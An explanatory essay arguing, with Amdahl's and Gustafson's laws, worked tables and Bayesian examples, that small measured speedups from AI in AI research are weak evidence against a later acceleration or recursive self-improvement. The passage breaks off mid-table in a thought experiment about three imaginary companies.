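# Why a small measured speedup from AI today is weak evidence against a later acceleration of AI research

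## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

AI research and development is the work that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do to make each new AI model more capable than the last. Since about 2023, the people doing this work have used AI models to help them. At first the models wrote short pieces of code that a person copied into a file. From 2025 they worked as agents, programs that edit files, run code and continue for hours unattended. Economists, forecasters and the companies themselves disagree about how much this speeds up the research, and about how much faster it will go once AI can do most of it.

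Early measurements of the speedup from AI were small. In early 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which AI slowed open-source software developers by about 20% on average, though they believed it had sped them up by about 20%, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) recounts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), however, cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Some readers took the small measurements as a reason to doubt such large forecasts, while others thought the measurements had little bearing on them. In November 2026, METR published an estimate, based on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)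 discloses, however, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter author thezvi, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

### The stages of AI research

A model gets its abilities from training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust its internal numbers using a very large body of text and exercises. The final training run of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is too expensive to base on guesses, so much of AI research is finding out beforehand what should go into it.

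Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from its training text if near-duplicates were removed first. She decides that this question is worth a month of her time, ahead of a change to the model's architecture or a new rule for adjusting its parameters. She designs a test with two small models, identical except for their training data, and chooses a score to compare them. She writes the code to filter the text, run the training and record the scores, and she fixes the bugs. She submits the jobs to a cluster of chips that she shares with her colleagues, then waits for a free slot and for the runs to finish. She interprets the results, which are noisy because two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. Finally, someone decides whether to use the filter in training the next large model.

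These stages depend on different inputs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that coding time mostly limits small experiments, while computing time limits large ones, and one mentioned a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve a model as small as GPT-2, yet it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

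Laboratories therefore spend most of their computing power on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. The computing power used for experiments is called experiment compute, and it is as much an input to research as the researchers are.

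AI helps more with some stages of research than others. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic also found that once Claude was producing much more code, human review became the new bottleneck, the step that limits overall progress however fast the others become.

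### Task speedup, researcher uplift and progress speedup

Someone who says AI makes research several times faster may mean any of three quantities, which can differ greatly for the same person in the same week.

**Task speedup** is how many times faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without it. The June essay describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, where Anthropic would have expected two to three days of work, a task speedup of perhaps ten. Anthropic chose this case as a showcase, so it is a poor guide to the typical task.

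**Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, across all the tasks of the job. Suppose the researcher with the near-duplicates works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on code. AI makes the coding 5 times faster and helps with nothing else. The same work now takes 2 hours of coding and 30 hours of everything else, so a task speedup of 5 gives an uplift of 40/32, or 1.25. Even if the coding took no time, she would still need the other 30 hours, so her uplift could not exceed 40/30, or about 1.33. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

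The figure of 1.25 holds only if she keeps doing the same mix of work, which people seldom do when one part of it becomes faster. METR (2026) separates uplift on old tasks (those she would have done without AI), uplift on new tasks (those she chooses once she has it) and uplift in value, which is what we want to know. Uplift in value should lie between the other two, provided that people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps them. If she keeps spending 10 hours a week on code, she produces what would once have taken 50 hours. Her whole week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 2. If the value of her work is a weighted product of code and everything else, as economists often assume, the uplift in value is about 1.5.

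So the same researcher using the same tool can truthfully report a speedup of 5, 2, 1.5 or 1.25, depending on the question. These figures differ even more when AI makes a kind of task so quick that people take it up only for that reason. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and a large time saving on one of them may add very little value.

Kwa also distinguishes serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 2 is worth as much as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything, while a parallel uplift of 2 is worth as much as having twice as many researchers. Extra researchers get in each other's way and can't speed up a series of steps in which each depends on the last, so a parallel uplift is usually worth less than a serial uplift of the same size.

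**Progress speedup** is the factor by which AI raises the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It is lower than researcher uplift wherever experiments wait for compute, because a researcher who finishes her code sooner still has to wait for chips. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress speedup equals serial uplift raised to the power 0.55 if the amount of compute stays the same. Under that rule, an uplift of 1.25 gives a progress speedup of about 1.13. The exponent is a judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues note that attempts to estimate how easily labour can replace compute have so far been inconclusive.

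| In the example | Factor |
|---|---|
| Task speedup on coding | 5 |
| Researcher uplift, same mix of tasks | 1.25 |
| Progress speedup, on Greenblatt's rule | about 1.13 |

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* similarly distinguishes the acceleration of research labour from the acceleration of software progress and of AI progress as a whole. The last two also depend on how scarce compute is and how much of progress comes from bigger computers.

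Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research can seem to conflict when they measure different quantities. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress, and a few months later Kwa estimated that the uplift of its researchers was probably above 2. Both can be right, since on Greenblatt's rule the pace doubles only when uplift reaches about 3.5. The gap is wider in the November assessment. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Scarce compute cannot explain the whole gap, because the same rule would turn an uplift of 12 into a progress speedup of nearly 4. Staff probably overestimate their own gain, as the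 developers in the 2025 trial did, and not everyone at the company used that model for the whole period.

Progress can also quicken because a company buys more chips or hires more people, so a faster pace alone does not establish a progress speedup in the sense above. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change at Anthropic, and attributed most of the change to AI. It also matters what is progressing. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes METR's estimate as applying to "well specified tasks". Cunningham and colleagues allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at the tasks that contribute to its own development and much more slowly at the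 other tasks an economy needs.

### Gradual and abrupt acceleration, and recursive self-improvement

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development disagree about how the speedup would arrive. In a gradual acceleration, the progress speedup grows by roughly the same proportion each year as automation advances. A laboratory might see a speedup of 1.2 one year, then 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3. In an abrupt acceleration, most of the speedup arrives within months, near full automation. The speedup might be 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in successive years, then reach 8 within the next year. People who have to prepare could see a gradual acceleration coming in the earlier figures. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated.

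Much of the public discussion uses another term, recursive self-improvement, inconsistently. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in a June 2026 essay that "we are not there yet". Scientific American's report on that essay set a lower bar, describing successors built with little human input. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written that it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Used loosely enough, the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as almost all do, whereas the strict sense refers to an event that has not happened yet.

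Even the strict sense leaves open what happens afterwards. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than humans could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reject that certainty. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the research may run short of something AI cannot supply, such as chips or data.

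They prefer to ask whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if staff and training compute stop growing. This depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 1% rise in efficiency must increase the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, including the help from better AI. If the flow rises by less, growth gradually dies out unless more people or chips are added. From a rough calibration, they estimate that the feedback is currently below this threshold but getting stronger.

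This condition is separate from whether the change is gradual or abrupt. Full automation could cause one sudden jump in the pace of research, which then levels off, and a feedback loop could pass the threshold while people still choose the research questions.

### The inference from small gains

The strongest argument against a sharp acceleration relies on more than one disappointing trial. By Anthropic's figures, the length of the software tasks its models could complete grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later. At that point, as Cunningham and colleagues note, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were still not conclusively above zero. After another year the models could handle twelve-hour tasks, and technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, which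 METR had some reason to think too high. Measured by task length, capability grew about 180-fold over the two years, while output perhaps doubled. Anyone who expects a sharp acceleration has to suppose that the next gains in capability will raise output much more than these did. These figures are what one would expect if human judgement and scarce computers set the pace of research, and on this argument larger gains should have appeared by now if AI were about to set it instead.

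Critics of this inference accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. They argue that while people still do a large part of the work, that part limits how much faster the whole can go, so even very capable AI yields a small total speedup. The speedup becomes large only when AI takes over most of the remaining work. On this view, early measurements would be small whether the later acceleration were gradual, abrupt or absent. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the small figure if a sharp acceleration is coming, divided by its probability if none is. The critics put that ratio near 1, which would make the small figure weak evidence either way.

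## Why can a small speedup today fit both gradual and abrupt acceleration?

The critics base their reply on arithmetic from computer engineering. The calculation that gave the researcher an uplift of 1.25 from a task speedup of 5 also gives her uplift at every later stage of automation. Her uplift stays small through most of the automation and then climbs steeply.

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s computer designers disagreed about whether to build one fast processor or connect many slower ones. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued for the single processor. He observed that for about ten years some 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production had gone on housekeeping, the work of managing data. This work seemed to run only in sequence, so extra processors could speed up only the rest. A specialised machine might halve that 40%, but he thought it highly improbable that any machine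 could cut it to a third of its size. If a fifth of the work stays in sequence, the whole can run at most 5 times faster, and if 13% does, at most about 7.5 times, so Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

His paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the argument as a formula, which for research work becomes:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the automated share, s is the task speedup on that share, and S is the overall speedup, which equals researcher uplift as long as the researcher keeps the same mix of tasks. The denominator is the time the old work now takes, as a fraction of the time it took before. The part that AI does not touch still takes 1 − p, and the part it helps with takes p/s.

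The table shows S when AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than a person.

| Automated share (p) | Time now needed for 100 hours of old work | Overall speedup (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.2 hours | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50.5 hours | 1.98 |
| 90% | 10.9 hours | 9.2 |
| 99% | 2 hours | 50 |
| 100% | 1 hour | 100 |

A 100-fold speedup on a task turns two weeks of work into 48 minutes, but a researcher who gets that speedup on a fifth of her work is only about 25% faster overall. An even better tool for the same fifth would add almost nothing, because the other four fifths would take as long as before.

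Most of the rise in the speedup S comes at the end because each hour saved matters more when less work is left. Cutting a hundred hours of work to 99 barely changes the speed, but cutting two hours to one doubles it. Automating the first half of the work gives a speedup of about 2, while going from 98% to 99% automated raises it from 50 to 100. Each further percentage point of automation adds to S roughly in proportion to S squared, so the next point adds about 0.016 at a share of 20% and about 1.1 at 90%.

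Gustafson shows the same pattern for a machine with 1,024 processors. A program that must do 4% of its work in sequence runs 24 times faster on it, one with 1% runs 91 times faster, and one with none runs 1,024 times faster. He called the curve of speedup against the sequential share "unforgivingly steep" near zero.

People who expect little from AI use the same law. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in general, where researchers also have to build telescopes, raise money and prove that an aircraft is safe. Duraisamy argues that even very powerful AI would relieve only some of these constraints. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about how large p will become, which the formula does not predict.

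### Two laboratories with the same first measurement

Under the law, the speedup rises steeply with the automated share, but the law has no term for time. Whether an acceleration is gradual or abrupt depends on how the automated share grows from year to year and on how well AI does each new task when it first takes the task over.

As an illustration, suppose two laboratories have each automated 20% of their research work, and AI does every task it takes over 100 times as fast as people do. In laboratory A, the automated share grows by 20 percentage points a year. In laboratory B, AI takes over a fifth of the remaining human work each year.

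| Year | A: automated share | A: uplift | B: automated share | B: uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.25 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.66 | 36% | 1.55 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.46 | 49% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.8 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 100 | 67% | 3.0 |

Laboratory B's uplift grows by about 24% every year, which is a gradual acceleration, while Laboratory A's multiplies by twenty in its last year. Both uplifts are 1.25 in year 0, and in year 1 the gap between A's 1.66 and B's 1.55 is smaller than the error in most productivity surveys. Progress speedup follows the same pattern. On Greenblatt's rule, A's progress speedup goes from 1.13 to 2.4 by year 3 and then to about 12.6, while B's goes from 1.13 to 1.8 over the whole period. A third laboratory, whose automated share stays at 20%, would also have an uplift of 1.25 in year 0 and would still have it in year 4.

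*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts from AI companies, government and universities kept talking past each other for much this reason. The report describes several pictures of how automation could go. In one, AI at first brings a boost of "say, 20%", which grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000 as AI handles more of the work. In another, AI also takes over more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In a third, AI automates coding and experiments but never learns to devise new research programmes. In a fourth, human researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. An early boost of 20% fits all four.

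The workshop's name for the third picture, the "Amdahl's law model", can mislead. Amdahl's law caps the speedup for a given automated share, but it doesn't prevent that share from growing. Inferring a plateau from the law also requires assuming that AI will never do the remaining tasks.

Laboratory A's leap also assumes that AI does the last fifth of the work 100 times faster than people from the day it takes over. Economic theory gives some reason to doubt this. In a study of automation across history, Jones and Tonetti derive that when automation proceeds continuously, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker. Productivity therefore doesn't rise at the handover itself, but afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

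Suppose instead that a laboratory hands another tenth of its work to AI each year, and that AI starts out only as fast as people on each task, then doubles its speed on that task every year. After five years AI does half of the work and the uplift is only 1.44. It reaches 3.3 in year 9, 5 in year 10, when the automated share reaches 100%, and 10 the year after. The uplift still rises late and ends up very large, but it never multiplies by twenty in a single year. The two assumptions about the handover give similar figures in the early years, so an early measurement can't decide between them. The later path depends on whether AI starts out barely adequate at the last tasks or far better than people. A model that could already run thousands of copies of itself and suddenly acquired good research judgement would fit laboratory A better.

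Feedback can also be present before anyone sees its effects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which better AI makes research more productive while the remaining problems get harder. The ratio between the two effects is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. But each round of feedback takes a whole development cycle, which limits how fast the effect can build up. If the number is 1.1 and the cycle takes six months, an extra improvement grows by at most about 21% a year, so it needs more than three and a half years to double. If the number is 2, it could double every six months. So a laboratory just above the threshold would look much like one just below it.

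Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, since a laboratory can also progress quickly by spending more on chips and staff. This result is theoretical and comes from a simple model, whose numerical scenarios are demonstrations rather than forecasts. Still, it suggests caution about inferring the strength of the feedback from the current speed.

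### One speedup, several causes

Even a perfectly accurate measurement of S doesn't show how AI produced the speedup. An uplift of 1.25 means work that took 100 hours now takes 80. AI can save those 20 hours by making a small part of the work take almost no time, or by speeding up nearly all of it a little. The table below works out three cases. Its last column gives the speedup if AI became perfect at the work it already helps with and took on nothing new.

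| What AI does now | Speedup now | Speedup if the same help became perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Does 20% of the work for free | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Does 40% of the work twice as fast | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Does 80% of the work a third faster (s = 4/3) | 1.25 | 5 |

The laboratory in the top row already gets the full benefit of this kind of help, so its speedup will rise only when AI learns to do different work. The laboratory in the bottom row uses AI in four fifths of its research, and a better model could raise its speedup from 1.25 to 5 without any change in what it uses AI for. A trial that recorded only the total time would measure the same speedup for both.

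Real laboratories probably mix these cases. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that nine core contributors to the model, which is built for mathematics and search, rated how independently AI could work on 11 kinds of task, using a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached the fourth level, where AI carries out the work on its own within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at the second level, where AI follows procedures that people specify and people handle the exceptions, and never rose above the third. So AI worked more independently on operational tasks than on design. These are nine people's opinions of their own project, and the ratings describe autonomy, not hours saved. Estimating how much more time better AI could save on the same tasks would also require knowing how many hours each kind of task used to take.

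According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the aggregate shares. Without the breakdown, an outsider can't tell whether a given speedup is close to its ceiling or far below it.

### When people do more of what became cheap

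Amdahl's law compares how long the same work takes before and after a speedup. Gustafson objected to that comparison after he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these programs was sequential. At those fractions the law allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team reported 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021.

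They got these figures by making the problems larger. A scientist with a stronger computer tends to use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, so that the run takes about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the sequential part hardly grows. Gustafson therefore measured the speedup against the time a single processor would need for the larger problem. If s′ and p′ are the fractions of time the parallel machine spends on sequential and parallel work, and N is the number of processors, the speedup is s′ + p′ × N.

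If the researcher still spends a quarter of her week on code, and AI makes her 5 times faster at it, the formula gives an uplift on new tasks of 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. Her uplift in value is between 1.25 and 2, depending on how well extra code can make up for having no extra time for her other work. She might run ten versions of an experiment where she once ran two, and so need less careful thought about which two to run.

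Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one kind of work can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, they can't replace each other at all. If AI does a share p of the tasks and people move to the rest, output in Tadepalli's model of research can reach at most (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people produce working alone, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0, this limit is 1/(1 − p), the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

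| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |

These are upper limits that a laboratory would reach only with unlimited AI labour, and a real laboratory would run short of computing power long before it approached 370. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, not from a study of AI researchers, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. Still, the table shows that Amdahl's law can understate the gain in output by a wide margin, and that the gap widens as the automated share grows.

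Because of this correction, a measured speedup can be read as evidence about automation only if one knows whether it measures the value of research output or the time needed for fixed tasks. If the elasticity is 0.61, AI would need to take over only about 8% of the work, at no cost, to raise the value of research by a factor of 1.25. A measured gain of that size in the value of output would then point to less automation than the plain law implies. A 1.25-fold speedup on fixed tasks, however, could go with a larger gain in what researchers produce.

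How much people gain by shifting their effort depends on the kind of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a task as something people must think through in sequence, so adding AI agents does not speed it up. On this view, Gustafson's correction holds mainly for routine problems, and a team with many agents would solve more of those in the same time but would not make faster progress on new ones. Amdahl's law may be the better guide if advances in AI depend on a few new ideas, while Gustafson's version may be closer if they depend on testing very many plausible small changes.

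The share itself is also hard to estimate. Researchers usually base it on how people spent their time before AI, which may differ from how much time the work needed. Someone who spent ten hours a week checking results may have needed all ten, or only four because the results were easy to reproduce. If they needed only four, the law is too pessimistic about the remaining work. But new work also appears, as at Anthropic, where the volume of AI-written code made human review a bottleneck, and this makes the law too optimistic. No published estimate separates the two effects.

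### How far a small speedup should move a belief

The examples so far show that a small speedup is compatible with very different futures. The likelihood ratio shows how far that speedup should change a belief in any one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to an abrupt acceleration later, and 70% to none. She then learns that AI currently speeds up researchers by a factor of at most 1.3. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, not measured.

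She thinks a speedup this small today has a probability of 0.8 if an abrupt acceleration is coming eventually, since the early stages look small on nearly any path. If none is coming, she puts the probability at 0.9, because AI could be quite useful without ever transforming research. In 1,000 worlds that match her beliefs, the acceleration comes in 300, and 240 of those show a small speedup today. It does not come in the other 700, and 630 of those show one. Of the 870 worlds with a small speedup, 240 go on to accelerate, which is about 28%. Her probability of an abrupt acceleration has fallen from 30% by only about two percentage points, because the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, is close to 1.

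A small speedup today is stronger evidence against an imminent acceleration, say within a year, because an abrupt acceleration that close would usually show some signs already. Laboratory A had an uplift of 4.8 a year before its leap and 2.5 a year before that. For an uplift of 1.3 to come just before full automation, AI would have to go from saving a quarter of the old time to saving nearly all of it within a year. This could happen if AI already helped a little with most of the work, as in the case where it made 80% of the work a third faster, so a small speedup can still occur when an acceleration is imminent. If the probability of that is 0.3, then 90 of the 300 accelerating worlds show a small speedup, against 630 of the others, and a 30% belief in an imminent acceleration falls to 12.5% (90 out of 720). The same observation lowered the belief in a later acceleration only from 30% to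 28%.

| Claim | Probability of a small speedup if the claim is true | Probability if there is no acceleration | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt acceleration later | 0.8 | 0.9 | 30% | 28% |
| Abrupt acceleration within a year | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30% | 12.5% |

Most forecasters give some probability to both an imminent and a later acceleration. If the 30% consisted of 10% for the first and 20% for the second, the small speedup would reduce the 10% to under 4% and the 20% only slightly. The total would fall to about 23%, with most of the loss coming from the early dates. It was therefore reasonable to push back a forecast because of the 2025 trials, but giving it up altogether required a further argument, for example that the remaining work is of a kind AI will never do.

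Under the same probabilities, a large speedup should raise the forecaster's belief in a later acceleration. A speedup above 1.3 had a probability of 0.2 if an acceleration was coming and 0.1 if not, so measuring one would have raised her belief from 30% to 46%. Kwa's estimate that uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2 exceeds that threshold, though she would first need to know how reliable the estimate is. It would be inconsistent to dismiss small measurements as uninformative while treating large ones as obvious evidence, or the reverse.

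Ten trials of early-2025 tools mostly measure the same automated share, so their likelihood ratios should not be multiplied as if the trials were independent. Small speedups year after year, as models improve, are stronger evidence, because each year rules out some of the dates when the acceleration could have come. These results barely weaken a forecast that gives no date, which raises the separate question of whether anything could test such a forecast.

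A sceptic could still point out that since 2024, the length of tasks AI can complete has grown 180-fold while output has perhaps doubled. Under Amdahl's law, uplift depends on the share of work that is automated, and task length is only an indirect sign of that share. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Using the time skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

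This conversion is hard to reconcile with the evidence if it is applied to real research. A 180-fold increase in task length is about seven and a half doublings, and if each one automated 60% of the remaining work, people would now do about a thousandth of what they did at the start. No survey suggests this. The likely explanation is that test tasks are easier to specify than real work. Toner and colleagues note that useful tasks are often "messy", with vague goals, a lot of background to learn and other people to deal with, and that tests contain very few such tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about a test of AI research engineering, on which AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. Success on that test does not show how an agent would cope with ambiguous goals, or with a long wait to learn whether a new algorithm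 helped. The sceptic therefore has a good argument against forecasts of imminent automation, which often rely on the trend in task length. The argument is weaker against later dates, because the automated share can still rise even if each doubling adds less to it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still below its threshold, which is also stronger evidence against an early acceleration than a later one. They put the threshold at a 15% rise in AI research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which is very likely an overestimate, but even that works out to about 9% a point. The uplift of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would give only 2% to 4%.

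However, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. In laboratory A, automation rises by an equal step each year, but the steps raise the uplift by 33%, then 48%, then 95%. An average over the first two steps would badly underestimate the third. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 likewise raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their model therefore does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

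### Reasons for acceleration have to come from elsewhere

A small speedup today should barely change a belief about acceleration in the distant future, whatever that belief was. Someone who thought it 30% likely should stay near 28%, and someone who thought it 1% likely should stay just below 1%. This is not a reason to expect an acceleration. Amdahl's law also applies if the automated share stops at 80% for good and research never goes more than 5 times faster.

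A positive case for later acceleration has to show that AI will keep taking over the remaining work, and that the resulting speedup will feed on itself. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to take over the human share of tasks fast enough. AI must also become more efficient, doing more research with each unit of computing power, fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If AI only takes on more kinds of task, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more of them. From historical data, Tadepalli estimates that the first condition is probably met comfortably, but that the second is borderline, because each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient and the minimum is 2.

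Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations that Tadepalli ran with different values for the uncertain inputs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only span the range of published estimates, and the estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of ten. The figure is still useful as a measure of uncertainty. With the evidence this evenly divided, a small productivity gain in 2025 can do little to settle whether an explosion will happen.

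*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, extends the model of Cunningham and colleagues to cover the choice of experiments. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress in algorithms sustains itself over a wide range of assumptions. The main requirement is that a parameter for the value of better researchers, as opposed to more of them, exceeds about 0.21. Estimates of that parameter run from 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of research spending still goes to people, only values in the upper half of that range are high enough, and once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, no value in the range is. On these assumptions, a laboratory that had automated most of its research could still lack the self-sustaining progress of one that had automated all of it.

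Forecasters seem to reason along similar lines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasting experts in the 2025 METR pilot study estimated the chance that, within the next few years, as much progress would happen in two years as happened from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. They treated the ability to do long research projects as important evidence, but they thought this acceleration was unlikely even if AI had that ability.

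## Could a small speedup instead be the sign of a lasting bottleneck?

Amdahl's law can explain why a small speedup today might precede a large one, but a sceptic can also use it to argue that the bottleneck will last. Suppose AI already does much of the work in a laboratory and progress has hardly quickened. Whatever AI does not speed up must then be limiting progress. If the limit is work that AI will never do well, or a shortage of chips, better models will add little more speed.

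### Tasks that stay slow

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) raises this objection to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues. By the essay's estimate, the forecast fits well over a century of human-speed research into a few years by assuming that AI will multiply the pace of research, eventually by more than 1,000. Speedups that large require nearly every part of the process to become faster, including cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. The essay's example has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes far better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but is little help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most about 100 times faster.

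A 100-fold speedup would still be an enormous acceleration, so the example counts more against 1,000-fold speedups than against a sharp acceleration in general. For Amdahl's law to keep the speedup at 2 permanently, AI would have to be unable to speed up half of the work, measured by the time it took before AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated a simpler version of the objection. Suppose researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments and AI can't speed that up at all. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Amdahl's law limits how much faster a fixed set of tasks can be done, but not how valuable the chosen tasks are. The critic accepted that good choices could make up for some slow tasks but not all, and expected AI to become good at running experiments long before it became good at choosing them.

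A commenter on the essay pointed out that the forecast's largest speedups come only after AI can do everything the best human researchers do, with 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast. At that stage no task is left to people, so even if the 10 hard-to-accelerate activities gained nothing from extra workers, AI would finish them in a thirtieth of the time. That raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 100 to 3,000. The critic conceded that the objection had rested largely on a misunderstanding of the forecast's stages, but still disagreed about how long AI would take to reach that one. The critic expects a period when AI's output on some tasks is too poor to use, during which many fast AI workers that choose experiments badly would not help much.

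The commenter had also suggested that a laboratory can often assign more AI labour to whatever is slow. Some evidence suggests that this works badly with current models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and the gains from better models might level off later. Tadepalli has a more general objection. The usual economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to a very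 large number of AIs that are mediocre researchers.

Another commenter argued that the law could favour AI, since AI may be strongest where people are slowest. Suppose 199 activities take people a year each and one takes 100 years, and an AI is half as fast as people on the 199 but 100 times as fast on the last. If all the activities can run side by side, people need 100 years and the AI needs 2. If they have to be done one after another, people need 299 years and the AI needs 399. The critic replied that AI research doesn't depend on one very slow task like this, and nobody in the discussion named such a task.

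In another reply, a commenter imagined copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematics, like AI research, involves many kinds of task, but the commenter expected it to advance more than 1,000 times faster because the copies could do all of them and need no laboratory. If AI research would not speed up in the same way, the reason must be something that extra researchers can't supply, most obviously experiment compute.

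### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) uses a thought experiment to argue that labour matters a great deal even when compute is fixed. It compares three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
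| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a frontier company | A few of the best, many ordinary hires | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

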